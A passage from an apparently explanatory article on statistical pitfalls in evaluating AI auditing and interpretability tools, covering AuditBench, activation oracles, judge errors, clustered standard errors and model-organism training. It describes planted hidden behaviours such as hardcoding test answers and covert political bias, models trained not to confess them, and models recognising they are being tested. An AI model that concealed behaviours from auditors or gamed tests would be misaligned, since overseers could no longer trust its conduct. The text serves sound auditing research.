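| Would an irrelevant stake shift its estimate? | 0.838 | 0.755 | −0.083 |
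| Mean | 0.849 | 0.817 | −0.032 |

With the observer's data, the oracle got worse on four tasks by an average of 0.076 and better on one by 0.142, so its mean score fell slightly. Someone who wanted to catch cheating on code would still choose the oracle with the lower mean.

The one improvement may be partly luck, because the original version of the coding test has only 40 items, half of them positive. With a test of that size, the two AUROCs would have standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.04, and a gap of 0.142 would be 1.8 times its standard error if the oracles had been tested on separate items. The coding test still has the same weight in the mean as the sycophancy test, whose original version has 1,500 items.

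The average score on AObench, a set of eleven tests by Bauer and colleagues, combines even more varied results. Some tests use yes-or-no questions about the model, such as whether it is about to revise its reasoning. Others require a specific answer, such as a secret word or a number from a sum. The rest measure how specific the oracle's description is, or check whether it contains invented details or changes when the same words come from a different context.

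In an average like this, the choice of metric for one task can change the result as much as an improvement to the oracle. After the usual adjustment for chance, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), the original oracle scores 0 on sycophancy with accuracy and 0.66 with AUROC. If the eleven tests have equal weight, switching that test to AUROC adds 0.06 to the average. The largest single improvement in the oracle's training, a new set of questions and answers, added 0.07.

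### Open-ended findings and free guesses

An open-ended finding has no margin or threshold, so its score depends on the marking rule. AuditBench counts a run as a success if any one of ten predictions matches, so an agent can succeed by chance. If each prediction had an independent 5 per cent chance of matching, the agent would succeed in 40 per cent of runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰) without learning anything. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent with only chat tools succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

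That doesn't mean the agent was guessing. Five per cent is far too high for a behaviour such as hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data. But it may be too low for flattery, which is so common in chatbots that an agent might list it without any evidence. An agent with a list of the benchmark's 14 behaviours could name ten of them and succeed on 71 per cent of the models. This will become a practical problem if future agents are trained on text about AuditBench. To measure how much luck contributes, researchers could run the agent on the untrained model and count how often its ten predictions match each planted behaviour.

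The rule also doesn't penalise false findings. An agent that reports the true behaviour and nine invented ones gets the same score as an agent that reports only the true one, although somebody using the first report would have nine false leads to follow. Some tools produce false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered the target models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions of misalignment. This lowered the agent's score only when the false leads distracted it from the real behaviour.

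One remedy is to report what share of the findings are true. This requires someone to check whether the target really behaves as reported, because a finding that doesn't match the planted behaviour may still be true. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, did not remove the faults that the original Llama model already had, so an agent may report a real problem that nobody planted. A partial solution that takes less work is to have the agent rank its predictions and to report separate success rates for its first guess, its first three and all ten.

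An auditor can avoid penalties for false findings by being vague. When Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle on new questions and answers, the judge at first counted more hallucinations, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that could be wrong. Researchers should therefore measure specificity and accuracy together, as AObench does. AObench's combined hallucination score is harder to interpret, because two of its four parts test whether the oracle can spot missing information and predict a hidden number. An oracle could improve its score by predicting numbers better while inventing as many details as before.

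### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can reject a correct finding or accept a wrong one. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a language model to tell good oracle answers from bad ones, even with explicit marking instructions. If researchers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the success rate. Suppose that it accepts a share s of correct findings and a share w of wrong ones. If the true success rate is p, the observed rate r will be:

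r = ps + (1 − p)w, so p = (r − w)/(s − w)

With s = 0.9 and w = 0.1, an observed rate of 36 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 32.5 per cent. The correction is proportionally much larger for a weak auditor, where an observed rate of 12 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 2.5 per cent.

By the same formula, if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the tool, w cancels out and the observed uplift is the true uplift multiplied by s − w, here 0.8. A poor judge therefore makes a useful tool look less useful than it is. But if the tool leads the agent to write longer or more technical reports, and the judge is more likely to accept such reports, the observed uplift can be positive even when the true uplift is zero.

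To estimate the judge's error rates, a person has to check a sample of its decisions. Donnelly and colleagues did this for a judge that read a model's reasoning for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. One author checked 35 pieces of reasoning that the judge had flagged and 15 that it hadn't, and agreed with the judge on 32 of the flagged pieces and all 15 of the others.

Because they chose the sample by the judge's verdict, these figures fit a different correction. Let a be the share of flags that are right and d the share of unflagged cases that the judge should have flagged:

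true rate = ra + (1 − r)d

If the judge flagged 40 per cent of a large set, the corrected rate would be 0.4 × 32/35 + 0.6 × 0, or 37 per cent. However, finding no missed cases among 15 unflagged ones is compatible with d being as high as 18 per cent, which would raise the corrected rate to 47 per cent. Checking more unflagged cases would reduce this uncertainty most. The values of a and d also change with the base rate, so researchers can't reuse them for a set in which positives are much rarer.

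A judge may also be much better on one category than on another. Donnelly's judge flagged two kinds of awareness: that a question looked like a test item, and that the user was trying to evaluate the model. Donnelly agreed with all 26 flags of the first kind but only 14 of the 18 flags of the second.

### Asking the oracle ten times

Bauer and colleagues also tried filtering out unreliable answers without a judge. They asked an oracle the same question ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and kept the result only if at least eight answers agreed. This trades coverage for precision. On the task of naming a secret word that a model organism won't say, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. The filter kept only 19.4 per cent of the items, but 94.3 per cent of those answers were right.

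Out of 100 items, a user who accepts every answer gets about 47 right and 53 wrong. With the filter, the user gets about 18 right and 1 wrong, and no answer for the other 81. The filter discards more than half of the correct answers, which is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more harm than missing a secret. Readers can't see this trade-off from the 94.3 per cent alone, so a paper should always report the share of items kept beside it.

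Agreement shows that an oracle's answers are consistent, but they can still be wrong. The oracle that answered "10" or "12" to almost every arithmetic problem would often have given matching answers, as would the one that always answered "No". Filtering by agreement can remove random errors, but researchers need cases with known answers to find out how many of an oracle's errors are random.

### Testing the metrics themselves

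Researchers can also test a metric by damaging a correct answer and checking whether the answer's score falls. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* for 18 metrics that researchers use or could use to score explanations of single neurons. A neuron's activation is one number, and an explanation such as "pets" predicts which inputs will make that number high.

A neuron that is active on pictures of pets illustrates the problem. The test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that also fit the explanation, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the explanation that also activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

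| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates on pets, the overly general explanation "animal" gets the same recall as "pet", and the overly narrow "dog" gets the same precision. Researchers often check explanations by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the explanation fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall.

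Their two sanity checks generalise the example. The missing-labels test removes the labels from a random half of the inputs marked as fitting the correct explanation, which makes the explanation too narrow. The extra-labels test marks random other inputs as fitting until the number of marked inputs doubles, which makes the explanation too general. A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001 in over 90 per cent of cases on both tests. It must do so for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

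Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table gives the results on real neurons for these and some of the others. The last column shows how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones in a separate experiment on neurons with known functions (1 is perfect).

| Metric | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Ranking of known answers |
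|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

AUROC fails because many concepts are rare. Suppose that a concept fits a share c of inputs and the neuron matches it perfectly. After the extra-labels test, the explanation also fits a share c/(1 − c) of the inactive inputs. For a yes/no label, AUROC is the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, so it falls from 1 to:

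1 − c/[2(1 − c)]

If the concept fits 10 per cent of inputs, the AUROC drops to 0.94. If it fits 1 in 1,000, the AUROC drops only to 0.9995, although half of the inputs that now fit the explanation don't activate the neuron. Precision and IoU both fall to 0.5. The AUROC's small drop is another case of the base-rate problem, which disappears when positives are common. For concepts that fit more than 10 per cent of inputs, every metric except recall detected the extra labels.

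Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a failing metric alone. The ranking experiment only moderately supports this advice. The three best metrics had all passed, but precision, which failed, ranked explanations almost as well as F1 and IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues also accept that a metric can pass and still have flaws. Cosine similarity passed both tests but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

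A good metric can also fail if the inputs are poorly chosen. To save money, some researchers calculate correlation on a sample made up half of the inputs that activate the neuron most and half of random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues used all the inputs, correlation detected the extra labels for nearly every neuron, but with this kind of sample it detected them for only 60 per cent of neurons. Most of the errors in an overly general explanation occur on ordinary inputs, and the sample contains few of those.

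## What counts as one independent observation?

In tests of auditors, runs on the same planted behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, so a test with hundreds of runs can still give an imprecise average. The usual standard error understates this imprecision because it treats the runs as independent. AuditBench, for example, has 896 runs for each auditing tool but only 14 behaviours.

### How AuditBench works

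Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench because earlier tests had only a few model organisms. Some of its 14 behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another responds to Anthropic researchers only with praise but treats everyone else normally.

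The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 target models. They taught the behaviour with either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 targets 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total. The default configuration was ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool.

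The best tools don't use the target's internals. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. Each of these tools also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the target's responses at once.

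| Agent's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (default) | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the five tools that read or change activations did as well as the three scaffolded ones. The overall results may overstate how well the tools work, because they include the 12 of 56 models on which the researchers tuned the tools. The scaffolded tools may also have an advantage because the limit on an investigation's length counts only the agent's own words, so an agent using one can see far more of the target's output for the same budget.

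### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a fixed set of a tool's outputs and made ten predictions straight away. In another, a stronger model, given the true behaviour, judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

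One reason is that agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it generates varied inputs without relying on the agent to think of them.

A tool can also distract the agent. Petri had already run hundreds of conversations with each target, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 that looked most worrying. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

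Even an agent that sees the right evidence may draw the wrong conclusion. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Another target becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

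All 11,648 AuditBench runs used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, so a tool's score measures how well that agent performs with the tool. More runs with the same agent wouldn't show whether a better one would change the ranking of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Why 896 runs may be worth only 28

The default agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its 896 runs, a rate that would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points if the runs were independent. But its chance of success must depend heavily on the behaviour, because it found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the deference to users in 17 of 64. If every run had the same 35.5 per cent chance of success, 64 runs would produce about 23 successes with a standard deviation of about 4, and 60 is nearly ten standard deviations above that.

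Runs on one behaviour form a cluster, and the within-cluster correlation r measures how alike their results are. Let p be the overall success rate and V the variance of the true success rates of the different behaviours. Then:

r = V / [p(1 − p)]

r is 0 if the agent finds every behaviour equally often, and 1 if it always finds some behaviours and never finds the others. When r is 1, one run per behaviour gives as much information as 64.

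To see what this does to the standard error, let σ² be the variance of one result, and add up the m results in one cluster. The variance of the total has m terms of σ², one for each result, and m(m − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of results. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average, and dividing that by k gives the variance of the average over k independent clusters of equal size:

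variance = σ²[1 + (m − 1)r] / (km)

Statisticians call 1 + (m − 1)r the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would be equally precise. AuditBench has k = 14 behaviours with m = 64 runs each. If r were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 63 × 0.5 = 32.5, and the 896 runs would have an effective sample size of about 28.

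| Within-cluster correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 896 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 216 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 123 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 16.8 | 53 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 28 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 64 | 14 | 12.8 |

Even a small correlation between runs in the same cluster greatly increases the standard error when clusters are large. A correlation of r = 0.05 is too weak to notice when comparing two runs, but it doubles the standard error if the cluster is large enough.

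A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for the default agent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it reliably finds flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. If it finds each of those three 94 per cent of the time, as it does the animal-welfare behaviour, the remaining nine behaviours (not counting deference to users) must average about 11 per cent for the overall rate to be 35.5 per cent. Those rates give a correlation of about 0.6. This check is rough because "reliably" could mean somewhat less than 94 per cent.

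The variance formula can also be split into two parts:

variance = σ²r/k + σ²(1 − r)/(km)

More runs per behaviour shrink only the second part. With r = 0.5, the standard error is 9.1 points with 16 runs per target. It would be about 10.1 with one run and 9.0 with an unlimited number. A later section considers how to divide a budget between runs and behaviours.

The right standard error depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how often the agent finds these particular 14 behaviours can ignore the first part, since the behaviours would be the same if the researchers repeated the test, and use a standard error of 1.1 points. Someone who wants to know how often it finds behaviours of this general kind needs both parts, which give 9.1 points. The naive figure of 1.6 points is wrong for both questions. Most readers care about the second question, but even the 9.1-point figure assumes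 that the 14 behaviours are like a random sample, and the researchers chose them by hand.

### The clustered standard error

Researchers don't need to know r to allow for clustering. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If all clusters are the same size, the formula reduces to:

SE² = (1/k²) × sum over clusters of (cluster's success rate − overall success rate)²

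Suppose an agent makes 16 runs on each of four behaviours and succeeds 15, 12, 4 and 1 times. The overall rate is 50 per cent, and the naive standard error for 64 runs is 6 points. The behaviours' rates are 94, 75, 25 and 6 per cent, which gives a clustered standard error of 18 points. More runs per behaviour affect the clustered standard error only by making each behaviour's rate more accurate.

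Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three published tests. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions are about the same passage. MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

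Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, from which we can calculate r. This correlation is roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. DROP and RACE-H have very different correlations even though both test reading comprehension, so researchers should calculate the clustered error from their own data rather than use a correlation from a similar test.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters and tend to be too small. In the four-behaviour example, dividing by k(k − 1) instead of k² raises the standard error from 18 to 21 points. With 14 behaviours that correction is small, but the 95% interval should also use the t distribution with 13 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.16. If AuditBench's standard error is 9.1 points, the interval for the default agent runs from about 16 to 55 per cent.

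The wide interval applies to each tool's success rate on its own. AuditBench may still reveal differences between tools, because every tool was tested on the same 14 behaviours and the results can be compared behaviour by behaviour.

### Repeating a question

Miller also works out how much precision researchers gain from asking a model the same question several times. Suppose that questions vary in difficulty, so that the chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between repeated answers is 1/6, which makes r one third. With K answers to each question, the variance of the overall score is (1 + 2/K)/3 of what it was with one answer:

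| Answers per question | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 16 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 67% |

Miller advises against trying to remove the variation between answers by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick its most likely next word. On true/false questions of the kind just described, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time would then always be right, and one that is right 40 per cent of the time would always be wrong. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking each question repeatedly cannot reduce it. The change can also shift the average score. Zero temperature would be just as misleading for an investigator agent, because it would replace a spread of possible investigations with a single one.

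### What each error bar covers

An error bar covers only the things that varied between the results used to calculate it. For a test like AuditBench, the main sources of variation are:

| Source of variation | Error bar that covers it | Number in AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's run | From repeated runs on the same target | 16 per target and tool |
| Behaviour | From runs clustered by behaviour | 14 |
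| Target model's training configuration | From targets trained in different ways to have the same behaviour | 4 |
| Training seed | From targets trained again by the same recipe | 1 |
| Prompt wording | From runs with reworded instructions | 1 |
| Judge | From several judges marking the same findings | 1 |

Clustering by behaviour also accounts for variation between runs and between targets, because both affect each behaviour's success rate. Clustering by target model would not be enough, because it would treat the four models with the same behaviour as independent, although an agent that never asks about animals will fail on all four.

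Rerunning the same judge on the same findings shows how often its verdicts change, but not whether it is consistently too lenient, because a lenient judge may pass the same wrong answer every time. Similarly, if a sentence in the agent's instructions steers it away from a good strategy, repeating the run won't reveal the problem, because every run uses the same instructions.

Runs can also be correlated because they use the same randomly generated data. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each target in advance and saved 50 conversations, so all 16 runs on a target read the same ones. If the behaviour happened not to appear in those conversations, all 16 runs lacked that evidence. The spread between those runs measures how differently agents use one set of Petri results, but not how much the results would change if Petri ran again.

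A mistake in training affects even more runs. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found that in about 20 per cent of them the target had continued past its own answer and generated a made-up reply from the user. Nearly all of these came from models trained with one of the two methods for discouraging confession. The cause was a bug in that method's data, in which an average of 11 per cent of the training examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. Half of the 56 models were trained with this method, so more runs would not have averaged out the bug's effect.

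The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. On the worst-affected model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent. The overall results seem to have changed little. The default agent's success rate was about 37 per cent in Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 summary and 35.5 per cent in the corrected paper.

### How little three seeds show

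A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Researchers often train a model with three different seeds and report the average and spread of the results. This is better than using one seed, but three values give very little information about how much the results vary.

Suppose that researchers train an auditor with three different seeds, and the three versions succeed on 50, 56 and 62 per cent of the test cases. The average is 56, the standard deviation is 6 and the standard error is 6/√3 ≈ 3.5. With only three values, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so the interval runs from 41 to 71 per cent. If the results follow a normal distribution, the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval that contains the true average only 81 per cent of the time. Plotting one standard error on each side, as is common, gives an interval that contains it only 58 per cent of the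 time.

The estimate of the spread is even less reliable. A standard deviation of 6 computed from three values is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 3 to 38, so near-identical results from three seeds may be luck.

Three seeds per method are also too few for some comparisons. A test based only on the order of the results can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if all three seeds of one method beat all three of the other, because 2 of the 20 possible arrangements are that extreme. A test that assumes normal distributions can give a p-value below 0.05 if the gap is large, but three values per method are too few to check that assumption.

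Repeating an experiment with different seeds measures variation only in the steps the seeds control. For example, training an activation oracle with three seeds shows how much its success depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on the target model if all three oracles are tested on the same one.

### Scores that change with the examples

A high correlation r means that extra runs add little, but in other tests a high r is desirable. If several measurements of the same thing disagree as much as measurements of different things, they aren't measuring a stable property. Statisticians use r for both purposes and usually call it the intraclass correlation.

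van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, applied it to scores for SAE features. To produce such a score, one language model explains a feature from example passages, and another uses the explanation to predict where the feature will be active. Researchers often compare kinds of SAE by these scores, which makes sense only if the scores depend mainly on the SAE.

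The study used four scoring methods:

- Simulation: predict how active the feature is, and correlate the predictions with its real activity.
- Detection: pick out the passages on which the feature is active.
- Fuzzing: judge whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that fit the explanation.
- Purity: check whether the feature is most active on passages that express the explained concept.

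The researchers varied one thing at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of ten example passages, two explaining models, three paraphrases of each explanation and three kinds of SAE. They did this for a small model, Pythia-160M, and a larger one, Apertus-8B. These are the estimated percentages of variance from each source, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| Scoring method | Text collection | Draw of examples | Explaining model | Paraphrase | Kind of SAE |
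|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The figures here come from the paper's full table, and some differ from those in its main text. For example, the table gives 50 per cent for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores, while the main text gives 59. With either set of figures, the four choices about the test together account for far more variance than the kind of SAE does.

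The exact percentages are less informative than they seem because they depend on which options the researchers compared. The text collections ranged from general web text to computer code, and a feature may legitimately behave differently on code. If the three kinds of SAE had been less alike, the choice of SAE would have accounted for a larger share. The five percentages in each row also add up to about 100, so they leave out real differences between features.

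The reported confidence intervals are also too narrow to support broad conclusions. The interval for the explaining model's share of simulation variance on Pythia is 4 to 7 per cent. But the study compared only two explaining models, which is almost no information about how much explaining models differ in general. The interval is presumably narrow because the study used a large number of features.

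The simulation scores of individual features were stable when only the wording of the explanation changed, with a correlation of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. When the draw of examples changed, the correlation was slightly below zero on both. One feature received almost identical explanations in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

On Pythia, the average simulation score over about 240 features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the draws differed only in the random choice of examples, averages over so many features should agree to within a few hundredths. Something else must have affected all the features in a draw at once, perhaps the passages used for scoring. This type of correlation counts such a shift as disagreement about each feature, which would also explain how the correlation can fall below zero.

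Detection gives clearer evidence that scores for single features are unstable. Its average on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, yet the correlation was only 0.18. An average score can therefore be stable while the individual feature scores are mostly noise. Few of the ten best features in one draw will be among the ten best in another.

Averaging over draws helps. If one draw has a correlation of r, the average of m draws has a reliability of:

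mr / [1 + (m − 1)r]

The denominator is the design effect again. Raising reliability from 0.18 to 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, takes about 14 draws. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers at least repeat the scoring on several draws and report the correlation. They used only one scoring model, so their results don't show how much the choice of scorer matters.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

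A circuit found by an automatic method is also an estimate from a sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied methods that look for the connections a model uses for a particular task. For each prompt, these methods estimate how much the model's output would change if one connection carried its signal from an altered prompt instead. They average these estimates over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects.

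A connection's importance varied a lot from prompt to prompt. When the researchers measured it exactly on GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the faster approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce this error to about a tenth of the mean, which is small for a very important connection, but a connection close to the cut-off can easily fall on either side of it.

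To see how much this affects the circuits, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets for each case by resampling the original prompts, and ran the whole search on each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of the same size with that overlap share about 72 per cent of their connections.

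The overlap was higher, at 0.79, when the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling old ones. That is surprising, because resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data. Resampling may exaggerate the instability here, since the bootstrap often works poorly when a result depends on a sharp cut-off, or the new datasets may have differed in some other way. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an overlap of 0.80, but that average covers only two of the three tasks.

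Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlaps were 0.086 for completing a span of years and 0.071 for naming the recipient of an object. They describe the circuit with an overlap of 0.086 as almost disjoint from the typical one. That may be too strong, because one circuit had 10 connections and the other 28. They shared 3, and the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 connections of the smaller one.

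On the span-of-years task, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of these six, even though they contain different connections. The recipient task is weaker evidence of instability. All seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so the method may have failed to find a working circuit. On the third task, making a verb agree with its subject, every overlap was above 0.5.

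An automatically found circuit from one dataset and one set of settings is a single observation, however many prompts went into it. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets, and the average circuit in their own resampling test is well below that threshold. This matters for auditors because published circuits can serve as answer keys, as they did in the study by Haklay and colleagues. An agent that disagrees with an automatically found circuit may be wrong, or it may have found a circuit that the same method would have produced from different prompts.

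## Does the result depend on how the test model was trained?

An auditor's success can depend as much on how researchers trained the model organism as on which behaviour they planted. The same behaviour may be easy to find in one model and almost undetectable in another that shows it just as often.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Most researchers start with a finished chat model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. They can use several kinds of data:

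- Transcripts: the model learns to imitate conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour.
- Documents: the model learns to predict invented texts, such as news articles, that describe the behaviour or take it for granted.
- Preferences: the model sees two answers to each prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the first answer more likely relative to the second.
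- Another model's answers: a "teacher" that already has the behaviour answers prompts, and a "student" learns to imitate the answers. Researchers call this distillation.

They can also mix unrelated text into any of these. A more expensive approach is to repeat part of the model's original training from an earlier version, with a small share of the data altered. The behaviour then develops alongside the model's ordinary behaviours, much as an accidental one might. Outsiders can do this only with models whose training data is public.

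Some organisms also need training not to confess their hidden behaviour. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues told a language model to play the same fictional assistant as their organisms and collected conversations in which it confessed to a hidden behaviour. They then rewrote its answers to remove the confession. They trained half of the organisms to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The KTO organisms confessed less often than the others.

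### Why narrow training leaves traces

Fine-tuning on a single subject can change a model's activations even when it is reading about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated an average difference at the middle layer:

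δ = average of (activation in the organism − activation in the original model)

Fine-tuning must have changed more than the model's response to relevant text, since δ contains information about the subject of the training. For example, when a model was trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words decoded from δ included "Culinary". When the researchers added δ to this model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake baking. An agent given this kind of information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

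Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by predicting cake-related text whatever the input. In support of this, removing the shift made the model organisms worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

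An interpretability tool could therefore score well by detecting a side effect of narrow training. It might then fail on a model that learned the same behaviour from a small part of a large, varied training set.

### The model organism lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods. Six used transcripts, documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated the original DPO stage of the model OLMo with less than 2.5 per cent of its data altered or added.

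With two base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, this makes 42 organisms. Retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders added 14, and retraining five submarine models on newly generated data added 5, for a total of 61. The researchers also distilled 96 students from these models and from models that were only instructed to show the behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student can pick up hidden traits from a teacher that shares its base.

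An organism that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often. They then checked each model on 435 new prompts that should trigger the behaviour. These are the rates for the OLMo models:

| Behaviour | Untrained model | Trained versions |
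|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines in military discussions | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The rates match closely in percentage points but less closely in relative terms. Training raised the Italian-food rate by 6 points in the weakest version and by nearly 12 in the strongest. Reaching similar rates also took very different amounts of training. For the submarine behaviour, DPO without unrelated data took 368 examples, while the integrated version took about 385,000, nearly all of them ordinary. A difference between two methods may therefore be partly due to learning rate or amount of data.

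The study used four interpretability methods, all applied to differences in activations between the organism and an earlier version of its base model:

- An activation oracle described the differences, and a language model that didn't know the behaviour tried to name it from the descriptions.
- Steering added the differences to the organism's activations, and a language model compared its answers with and without steering. A judge scored the resulting guess from 1 to 5.
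- The logit lens turned the differences into words, and a judge that knew the behaviour added up the probability on related words.
- The Jacobian lens did the same after correcting for how the model's representations change between layers.

The two lens scores measure whether words related to the behaviour appear in the lens output, not whether an auditor who didn't know the behaviour would have recognised it.

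### How much the training method mattered

These are the logit-lens results for the OLMo submarine models, at the model's last layer:

| Training method | Rate of the behaviour | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
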